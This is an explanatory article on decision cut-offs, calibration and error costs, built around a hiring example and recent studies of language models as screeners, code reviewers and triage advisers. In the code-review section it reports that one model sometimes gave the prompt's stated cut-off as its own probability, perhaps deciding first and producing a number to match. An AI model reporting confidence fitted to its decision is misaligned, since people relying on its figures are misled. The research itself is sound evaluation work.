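The AUC also assumes costs, but the assumption is harder to see. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, the AUC depends on the average regret over a set of cut-offs, and that the model's own scores determine how much weight each cut-off gets. The five-band model, which has an AUC of 0.88, gives 60% of applicants a probability of 0.05 or less, so 60% of the weight goes to cut-offs at which a wrong rejection is at least 19 times as costly as a wrong acceptance. Such costs would be absurd for a job offer. A different model would produce different weights, so comparing two models by AUC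 can mean judging them by different costs.

The AUC makes more sense when a firm has a limited number of places and doesn't yet know how many. If the number is fixed and the firm must fill every place, the cost ratio doesn't affect which model is best. Each extra suitable person accepted means one fewer wrong acceptance and one fewer wrong rejection, so the best model is the one that selects the largest number of suitable people.

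## Can a model's score be treated as a probability?

The five-band example has so far assumed that the model's probabilities are correct, meaning that a share p of the people with a score of p are suitable. The cut-off formula depends on this assumption.

Suppose the model gives the top band a probability of 0.90, but only 80% of the people in it are suitable. The cut-off for a job offer is 0.833, so the firm hires all 80 people in the band. Of these, 16 are unsuitable, and at a loss of 5 each they add up to 80. The firm also rejects the 128 suitable people in the other bands, at a loss of 1 each, which brings its total loss to 208. If it had hired nobody, it would have lost only the 192 suitable applicants, for a total loss of 192. The firm therefore does worse with the model than without it, because one of the model's probabilities is ten percentage points too high.

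A larger error can be harmless if it is far from the cut-off. If 75% of the 120 people in the 0.55 band were suitable, the model's estimate for them would be 0.20 too low. The firm would still be right not to make them offers, because 0.75 is below the cut-off of 0.833. At the CV screen, where the cut-off is 0.10, neither error changes a decision. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model can support the best decisions even if it is calibrated only at the cut-off, as long as it puts cases on the correct side.

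The firm has to check this for each range of scores, because the average over everyone it accepts can look fine even when the scores in one range are wrong. Suppose only 5% of the 0.20 band were suitable. The firm would interview 400 people, and 148 of them (37%) would be suitable, far more than the 10% the cut-off requires. But half of the interviews would be with people in the 0.20 band, and these would be a mistake, because each has an expected loss of 0.95, against 0.45 for a rejection.

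### What calibration guarantees

If a model is calibrated, a firm that decides by the score alone can't do better than apply the cut-off. This is true for any costs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who weigh errors differently can therefore all use the same calibrated model. The paper also warns that many models aren't calibrated. A neural network that sorts cases into classes usually rescales its raw outputs to lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling doesn't make them match real frequencies.

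A calibrated model can still be uninformative. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a model that predicts the average for everyone. In the hiring example, it would give all 1,000 applicants a probability of 0.20, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help to choose between them. Two calibrated models can also give the same person different probabilities, because each model groups her with different people.

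Calibration also holds only on average over everyone with the same score. Suppose the 80 people in the top band are 60 experienced applicants, of whom 56 are suitable, and 20 career changers, of whom 16 are. The model correctly predicts that 90% of the band is suitable, but only 80% of the career changers are, so hiring them costs the firm more than rejecting them. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires the probabilities to be right within each of many overlapping groups. It would rule out this error, but Hullman and colleagues consider the amount of data it needs impractical in many common situations.

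### Measuring calibration

The usual check for calibration is to group past cases into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of positive outcomes. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained.

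| Predicted probability | Problems | Average prediction | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a table as the average gap between prediction and outcome, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. The first bin has a gap of 0.477 and holds 42 of the 87 problems, so it contributes 0.230. The five bins together give an ECE of 0.513, with about 54 successes predicted and nine observed.

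The ECE does not depend on where the cut-off is. In the hiring example, the costly error in the top band adds 0.10 × 80/1,000 = 0.008 to the ECE, while the harmless error in the 0.55 band adds 0.20 × 120/1,000 = 0.024. A firm choosing between two models by ECE could therefore pick the one that loses it money. This risk is particularly high in hiring because offers go to a small group at the top, and errors in that group's scores barely affect an average over all applicants.

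The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose the top band contains eight fewer suitable people than predicted and the 0.55 band contains eight more. If the firm puts both bands in one bin, the average prediction is 0.69 and 69% of the people are suitable, so the measured error is zero. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the ECE with ten equal bins, but relies mainly on the Brier score because it needs no bins. However, the Brier score also reflects how well the model separates the two groups, so a bad score doesn't necessarily mean bad calibration.

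Tiny changes in the predictions can also have a large effect on the ECE. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. The ECE is about 0.50, but changing every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to exactly 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Some newer measures therefore put the error at only about 0.0001. Anyone who relied on that low figure and took an umbrella whenever the forecast was at least 50% would be wrong every day.

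Chance makes all these measurements uncertain. If 90% of top-band applicants are suitable in the long run, the share among 80 hires will usually lie between 83% and 97%. If the true figure is 80%, it will usually lie between 71% and 89%. A firm that observes 86% therefore can't tell whether the true figure is 90%, in which case it should hire the band, or 80%, in which case it should reject it. The two ranges overlap until the firm has about 200 hires.

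### What miscalibration costs

A measure based on decisions avoids some of these problems. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) compares the outcome of trusting the predictions with the outcome of first correcting each prediction to the actual frequency. For the overrated top band, the difference is 16 (208 − 192) at the job offer and zero at the CV screen.

Their Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such difference over all possible decision problems with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In their example, a forecaster predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on half of all days and 0.6 on the rest, but it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. The ECE is 0.2. Someone with a cut-off of 0.5 loses nothing from the miscalibration, because both forecasts are on the correct side of the cut-off. But someone who loses 1 by getting wet and 2/3 by carrying an umbrella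 for nothing has a cut-off of 0.4, so she takes the umbrella every day. On days with a 0.4 forecast, she loses 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 on average, while she would lose 0.2 by leaving it at home.

Hu and Wu prove that the CDL always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.01 therefore has a CDL between 0.0001 and 0.02. This wide range means the ECE often greatly overstates the harm.

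A low ECE limits the loss only relative to the largest payoff at stake, which may be very large. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, show this with a model that is certain about everyone. Suppose a wrong rejection has a loss of 1 and a wrong acceptance a loss of 99, so the firm should accept only applicants who are at least 99% likely to be suitable. The model gives every applicant a probability of 1, but 95% are suitable, so the ECE is only 0.05. Accepting an applicant has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, while rejecting her has an expected loss of 0.95. A firm that relies on the model accepts everyone, which adds 4 to its expected loss for each applicant.

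The CDL is useful for a developer who doesn't know how customers will use a model. An employer that knows its costs should instead calculate the loss at its own cut-off, using past candidates.

### Repairing the probabilities

If a model ranks people well but its probabilities are wrong, a firm can often correct them with outcomes from cases that were not in the training data. The simplest methods work on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Platt scaling replaces the model's log-odds with

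a + b × log-odds

and chooses the a and b that best fit the outcomes. The intercept a moves everyone up or down, and the slope b makes the predictions more or less extreme.

Temperature scaling changes only the slope, by dividing the log-odds by a temperature T. With T = 2, the odds become their square root, so 0.90 (odds of 9) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3). *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the method as widely used. Temperature scaling can help when a model's high probabilities are too high and its low ones are too low, but not when its probabilities are too high for everybody.

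For example, a temperature of about 1.58 would correct the top band from 0.90 to 0.80. It would also raise the 0.05 band to 0.135 and the 0.03 band to just over 0.10, although both were already correct. Everyone would then pass the CV screen, and the firm's loss there would rise from 428 to 808. A temperature fitted to all the outcomes would be less extreme, but no single temperature can correct the top band without changing the others.

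Isotonic regression converts scores into probabilities, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts past cases by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group had the lower success rate. For example, if 70% of people scoring 0.80 were suitable but only 60% of those scoring 0.85, it gives both groups the suitability rate of the two combined. This flexibility makes it more likely than Platt scaling to fit chance variation, so a firm with few recorded outcomes is better off with Platt scaling.

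These repairs don't make a model better at telling good applicants from bad ones. Platt and temperature scaling with a positive slope preserve the ranking of applicants, and isotonic regression can change it only by adding ties. The repairs may still be more useful than a better model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, recommends calibrating on a held-out part of the data before deployment, then setting the cut-off from an explicit cost ratio. On its single dataset, the choice of cut-off mattered more than the choice among strong models.

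The outcomes used to correct a model's scores have to come from the same kind of decision. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models that judge whether answers are correct, and corrected their scores with Platt scaling fitted on subjects other than the one being judged. The system accepted an answer if the confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, at a loss of 0.5. The correction pushed many scores below the cut-off, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An employer therefore has reason to be wary of correcting a model's scores for nurses with data on programmers.

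A firm can also skip the probabilities and choose the cut-off that worked best on past cases, but that cut-off may produce more errors than the firm intended. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested cut-offs for automated decisions such as allowing or blocking a message. Simple methods of choosing a cut-off exceeded the intended error rate in roughly half of the settings. A method called Learn Then Test, which allows for the limited size of the sample, exceeded it in 7.8% of settings, but took the more useful action less often.

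### When the base rate changes

A model that was calibrated on its training data can be miscalibrated when an employer uses it. Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, even when one kind is much rarer in practice. If only the base rate differs between training and use, the employer can correct the scores without collecting new outcome data.

The correction is Elkan's conversion between base rates. Dividing the score's odds by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, which the firm then multiplies by its own prior odds. With π₀ for the base rate in the training data and π for the base rate among the firm's applicants:

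corrected odds = score odds × (1−π₀)/π₀ × π/(1−π)

Suppose half of the people in the training data were suitable, but only 20% of the firm's applicants are. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. Dividing by the training odds of 1 and multiplying by the firm's odds of 1/4 gives corrected odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.692. This reverses the decision on a job offer, because hiring the applicant now has an expected loss of 0.308 × 5 = 1.54, while rejecting her has an expected loss of 0.692. The firm would make the same decisions if it left the scores unchanged and raised the cut-offs from 0.833 to 0.952 for an offer and from 0.10 to 0.31 for an interview.

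The correction subtracts 1.39 from everyone's log-odds. It is therefore Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept calculated from the two base rates rather than fitted to outcomes.

The correction is exact when developers balanced the data by sampling suitable and unsuitable people separately, because the mix of people within each group stays the same. Flores and colleagues argue that it also fits many medical cases, in which a disease produces the same symptoms wherever it occurs but is more common in some places. Hiring is less clear, because the training and experience on a CV help to create ability as well as reveal it.

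The correction can make the probabilities less accurate when the mix of CVs changes instead. Suppose a job advert spreads widely and 1,000 more people apply, all like those in the 0.03 band. The base rate falls from 20% to 11.5%, but people in the top band still have a 0.90 probability of doing well. A firm that applied the formula would lower that to 0.82, just under the cut-off, and reject all 80 of them. Before correcting anything, the firm should check whether people with the same CV have become less likely to do well, or whether more people with weak CVs are applying.

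The firm often knows the base rate only roughly. If the rate is between 10% and 30%, the balanced model's cut-off score for a job offer lies between 0.92 and 0.98, so the model has to be accurate throughout that range of scores. Flores and colleagues propose judging models by their average performance over such a range of base rates, taking the costs of errors into account.

### A more cautious cut-off

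Some miscalibration will remain after any repair. Rothblum and Yona choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret for a decision-maker who knows only that the miscalibration is at most α. This applies Savage's minimax regret rule to uncertainty about the model.

Suppose each score s is within α of the true frequency, and let t be the standard cut-off. If the firm accepts someone, the worst case is a true probability of s − α. If it rejects her, the worst case is s + α. The regrets are

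accept: (c_FP + c_FN) × (t − s + α)

reject: (c_FP + c_FN) × (s + α − t)

The two worst-case regrets are equal when s = t, so doubt in both directions cancels out and the standard cut-off is still best. This fails near the ends of the scale because a probability can't be above 1 or below 0. When s + α would be more than 1, the worst-case regret from rejecting is only (c_FP + c_FN) × (1 − t). Setting this equal to the worst-case regret from accepting gives a cut-off of 2t − (1 − α), which is higher than t. The same argument near 0 gives a cut-off of 2t − α, which is lower than t.

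The cut-off therefore moves only if it is within α of 0 or 1, and it moves towards whichever is nearer. So a firm that fears bad hires will hire fewer people, while one that fears missing good applicants will interview more.

If α limits only the average error (the ECE), a few people's scores may be much further off, so the cut-off moves further. Near 1 it becomes αt/(1 − t), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies both versions to the hiring example.

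| α | CV screen, every score within α | CV screen, average error up to α | Job offer, every score within α | Job offer, average error up to α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 (accept all) | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.20 | 0 (accept all) | 0 (accept all) | 0.867 | 1 |

With an α of 0.10, the firm still hires the top band, even though it loses 16 if the true share is 0.80. It hires them because the true share could also be 1.00, and rejecting them would then produce a regret of 1.0 per person, compared with 0.2 from hiring them at 0.80.

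Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on records of 2,159 patients with head injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The cautious cut-off helped when they trained the model on little data. With more data, setting the cut-off for a large error made decisions worse. They also trained a model without data on which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen. It was poorly calibrated for those patients, and at some cut-offs using it was worse than using no model. A cautious cut-off with an α of 0.2 effectively removed that harm.

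The rule makes most sense for a new job or an unfamiliar group of applicants, where the firm doesn't know whether the model's scores are too high or too low. Once outcomes show that they are too high, it is wasteful to keep guarding against low scores, and the firm should correct the scores instead.

### Are language models calibrated?

Two common ways to get a probability from a language model are to ask the model to state one and to read the probability it assigns to a particular next word, such as "yes". Many commercial providers restrict access to these next-word probabilities.

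Older models were often reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions until developers trained them to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that learning to predict text should produce calibrated answers under certain conditions, but that there is no comparable reason to expect calibration from later reinforcement learning. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because the model may be unable to predict its own answer before it starts.

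Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 of them 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, which scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

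In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. In the easier version of the test, its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. With a cost ratio of 5, someone who trusted the stated confidence would accept all of them, although the share that were right is just below the 83.3% cut-off. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

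Stated probabilities can be useful for ranking even when they are far too high. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, a problem the model solved had a higher stated probability than one it didn't solve about 71% of the time. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, and 7.1% of the rest. Someone with time for only 17 problems could use the ranking to choose them, but couldn't rely on the stated probabilities to decide whether any of them is worth the effort.

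These tests measure whether a model knows when its own answer is right, but an employer needs the probability that a particular person will do well, and two people with identical CVs can turn out differently. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested such predictions on 31 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. They used next-word probabilities from four models released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are dated. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B ranked cases fairly well, with median AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with median ECEs of 0.24 and 0.17.

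The predicted probabilities were often too high or too low across the whole range. The models had learned which features mattered but not how common the outcome was. If newer models make the same error, shifting the intercept would correct much of it, and a firm would need only a modest number of observed outcomes to estimate the shift.

Models estimate probabilities much better when they have relevant frequencies to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave language models the results of many AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate the success rate of one more. The estimates were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But an overall success rate is easier to predict than what one person will do, and few employers have such a complete record of comparable cases.

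### Do their hiring judgements follow qualifications?

A language model's score can't become a useful probability unless it responds to what makes applicants suitable. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models meet the minimum requirement of preferring a candidate who has everything another candidate has and more.

The study used 186 real job adverts. Two language models wrote a CV for each that met exactly the required qualifications. Weaker versions left out one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions added preferred ones. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could either choose the better candidate or abstain. The table shows how often five of them chose correctly. Each range covers the results for the two models that wrote the CVs.

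| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models detected large differences almost every time but missed more of the small ones, which probably matter most among applicants near a cut-off. Most errors were abstentions, and the typical model picked the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. This is reassuring if a recruiter reviews the undecided pairs, but less so if the software drops them.

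The models also had to recognise when two candidates were equally qualified. When the CVs contained irrelevant personal details, most models failed to abstain in more than 10% of such pairs. Some said they chose a candidate for better formatting, even though the formatting was similar. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found a related weakness in small models. When a CV's presentation changed but the candidate's competence did not, these models changed their decisions much more often than simple keyword-matching programs, which did so only 4–5% of the time.

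Artificial CVs probably make the task too easy. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real CVs from an online forum instead, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. They describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, and it can't show whether the preferred candidates would have done the job better.

Turning such judgements into numbers is still a problem with newer models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score, out of 100, that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A candidate with a score of 65 would pass with the first two models and fail with the others. The researchers call this poor calibration, but the study had no data on job performance, so the result shows only that the models' scales differ. When asked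 to check requirements one by one, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An employer should treat such a score as having an unknown scale. It can score past candidates with one model and one prompt, check what share of those at each score did well, and use the results to fit a correction. The employer has to repeat this whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since even mentioning the costs of errors may change the scores. Getting the outcomes is the hardest part, because the employer never learns how the candidates it rejected would have done.

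## Should the model be told the costs?

An applicant's probability of being suitable depends on the evidence about her, while the costs of the two errors determine how high that probability must be before the firm accepts her. If a bad hire becomes twice as expensive, the firm should raise its cut-off for an offer, but her probability shouldn't change, because her CV is the same.

A firm can put the CV and the costs into one prompt and ask a language model for both a probability and a decision. Alternatively, it can give the model only the CV, ask only for a probability, and use ordinary code to apply the cut-off.

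The single prompt is simpler, but the costs may affect the probability the model reports. Suppose a model reports 0.8 instead of 0.9 because the prompt warns that bad hires are expensive. The cut-off of 0.833 already allows for that expense, so the firm counts it twice and rejects someone it should have hired. The firm would also struggle to correct such probabilities with past outcomes, because a correction fitted under one set of costs might not work under another.

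### Code reviewers and a ten-to-one cost rule

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested both designs on code review, in which a model accepts or rejects a proposed change to a program, called a patch. For each of 360 problems reported in Python projects, they chose two AI-written patches, one that had passed automated tests and one that had failed. They therefore knew whether each patch worked, even if a model rejected it. Four models reviewed the 720 patches and gave 15,792 responses in all.

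In the main comparison, each model reviewed 400 patches under two prompts. One set the cost of either error at 1. The other raised the cost of accepting a bad patch to 10 and stated the resulting cut-off, which was to reject any patch with at least a 1/11 (about 9%) probability of failure. The prompts were otherwise the same, and both included a warning or an all-clear from a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

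The reported probability of failure moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some of this movement is noise, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure the noise, the researchers repeated some calls unchanged. The table compares the average movement, in percentage points, on 40 cases per model.

| Reviewer | Cost rule changed | Nothing changed | Difference (95% interval) |
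|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

Changing the cost rule moved the probability by more than noise in three of the models, while DeepSeek's difference could be chance. On average across all four models, the probability moved by 8.9 points when nothing changed and by 13.3 points when the cost rule changed. The headline range of 13.6 to 16.9 points therefore overstates the effect of the costs.

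The effect on decisions was still large. Each problem has one good patch and one bad one, so rejecting both gives a loss of 1, and accepting the bad one gives a loss of 10. The next table gives the average loss per problem under the 10:1 rule.

| Reviewer | Model's own decisions | Cut-off applied in code to the same probabilities | Cut-off applied in code to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
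|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than a rule that rejects everything. GPT-5.5 lost 3.74 per problem, so it must have accepted at least 27% of the bad patches. Failure to apply the cut-off explains little of this, because three of the models made the decision their own probabilities implied in 88% to 98% of cases. The probabilities themselves had become less accurate. Three models reported lower probabilities of failure, on average, when accepting a bad patch carried a larger penalty.

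Mistral's answers suggest one way a cost rule can affect the probability a model reports. In a separate set of calls, the researchers replaced Gemini's verdict with a warning or an all-clear they assigned themselves. When they assigned an all-clear, Mistral reported exactly the stated cut-off as its probability in 37 of 80 cases. It never reported that number in the 80 matching cases where the prompt didn't contain it. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have decided first and then produced a probability to match. The cost and the cut-off always changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the shift.

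The last column of the table shows the harm done by the 10:1 rule. It doesn't test whether leaving costs out of the prompt helps, because the equal-cost prompt also stated costs and asked for a decision. The losses fell mainly because the code rejected nearly everything, accepting at most 2.25% of the patches.

Kudum and colleagues also tested full separation. They asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs, calibrated the answers on other projects, combined them with Gemini's score and applied the cut-off in code. At 10:1, a patch needed a probability of passing above 91% to be accepted. No patch reached that with any model, so the pipeline accepted nothing and lost exactly 1 per problem. The models' probabilities were too weak for such a strict standard. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.222 to 0.250, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.250.

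When the two errors cost the same, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per problem. When the models made the decision themselves in the single prompt, they lost between 0.71 and 0.97, and Grok and Mistral lost slightly less than they did in the pipeline. So the pipeline prevented large losses when one error cost ten times as much as the other, but made little difference when the costs were equal.

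Code was also better than the models at taking a second opinion into account. In another test, the researchers told the models that a second opinion, either a warning or an all-clear, was right 55%, 80% or 95% of the time. At 80%, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, so code can multiply the odds of failure by 4. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and reliability, this produced more accurate probabilities than asking the model to make the adjustment.

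### Two kinds of error in small models

A single prompt can fail because the stated costs change the model's probability estimate or because the model's decision contradicts that estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured each failure separately in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took 10 records from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and student dropouts, and rewrote each record as a short description. Six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families each estimated the probability of the outcome five times from the description alone, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. In a new conversation, each model saw the same description along with a decision to make, and gave a probability and an action.

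The decisions used five pairs of costs, with cut-offs from 0.09 to 0.91, and each pair was presented in eight ways. The model might have to choose whether to buy insurance, place a bet, or take a fixed fee instead of payment by results. All eight versions of a pair had the same cut-off, but no prompt included it.

Belief distortion is the gap between the model's original probability and the one it gives with its decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, the gap was 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between calls. In the hiring example, a shift of 0.07 would be enough to move the top band below the cut-off for an offer.

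Belief-conditional error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same answer. If a model reports a probability of 0.30 and the costs put the cut-off for acting at 0.17, failing to act counts as an error, even if 0.30 is a poor estimate. The models made this error in a quarter to a half of their decisions, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin, and the larger models were hardly better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the rate to 5–8% for three of the models, but for the other three it was still 15–50%.

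The models also failed to notice when they lacked the information to decide. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes an intervention takes, and asked the model which cost was missing, if any. When they answered without reasoning first, the models were right in 11% to 43% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. A recruiter who writes "we can't afford a bad hire" also gives only one of the two costs, so a model that decides anyway is using a cost ratio that nobody chose.

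Further training fixed much of this. The researchers trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the action that followed from it. Training on short answers reduced belief distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made contradictions rarer in every model, including on five datasets left out of the training. It worked less well when the training left out a whole type of decision, such as bets and trades, and 16% to 43% of decisions then still contradicted the stated probability.

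Similar training raised the share of correct answers about missing costs to between 85% and 99.7%. But models trained to check for missing costs and decide in the same answer made worse decisions. The researchers therefore used one trained model to check the costs and pass complete cases to another, which reasoned step by step and decided. For five of the six models, this system got 88% to 99% of cases right from start to finish.

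"Right" here means consistent with the model's own probability, which may itself be wrong. A firm that has its two costs as numbers doesn't need the training, because code can compare a probability with a cut-off without error. The training is more useful when the costs are described in prose and the firm can't use a larger model, for example because its data must stay on its own computers.

### Do larger models keep the two apart?

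Results for larger models are mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with a method called RiskEval. The models could answer an exam question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide hardly helped.

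Applying the cut-off in code to the models' stated confidence raised all ten scores on the hardest exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to just below 0 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the models were overconfident, which a correct cut-off can't make up for, so all ten scores stayed below the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

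RiskEval and the code-review study differ on whether telling a model the costs changes the probability it states. In RiskEval, average stated confidence stayed flat as the penalties rose. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because upward and downward shifts can cancel out. In the code reviews, Grok's average probability of failure also barely changed, although its individual answers moved a good deal. But the other three reviewers' averages fell by 7 to 10 points, and a shift like that would have shown up in RiskEval's average. The models in RiskEval also rated their own answers and never saw the cut-off, while the code reviewers rated someone else's work and did see it. Neither study can show which of these differences mattered.

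An earlier study by some of the researchers who tested the small models is more favourable. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, on four medical tasks. If a stated probability contains all the model's information about the outcome, adding the model's diagnosis shouldn't improve a prediction of that outcome. Adding it cut the prediction error by only about 5% to 6% on average for the two stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

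The medical result is compatible with the poor results in RiskEval, because the medical study didn't tell the models how bad each kind of error would be. A model that acts whenever its probability is above 50% could pass the medical test, since its decisions follow its probabilities, but still fail RiskEval because it never adjusts its cut-off. The medical result counts slightly against the pipeline, which discards any information in the model's decision that isn't in its probability.

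Some newer models do adjust their cut-offs when the prompt states the costs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely patients were to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send them to an emergency department. They then calculated the cost ratio that best explained each model's recommendations. For GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering, this ratio closely matched the one in the prompt over most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the ratio in the prompt was extreme.

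Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. They tested whether one number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to all the prompts. This number predicted the most capable models' answers well, and a single stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra also used a cut-off close to the intended one, whether the prompt stated the cut-off, the costs or the terms of a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

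Older models are much more sensitive to wording. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on diabetes risk, with three phrasings of the same cost ratio. Raising the cost of an error moved decisions in the right direction for both kinds of error in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. These were the two larger models with the same phrasing.

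### The case for separation and its limits

The worst option is to ask for a decision without stating any costs, because the model then applies its own cut-off, which the firm can't see. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that these cut-offs varied widely between models and with how much a model reasoned. They also re-examined an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt set the cost of a missed emergency at five or ten times that of an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

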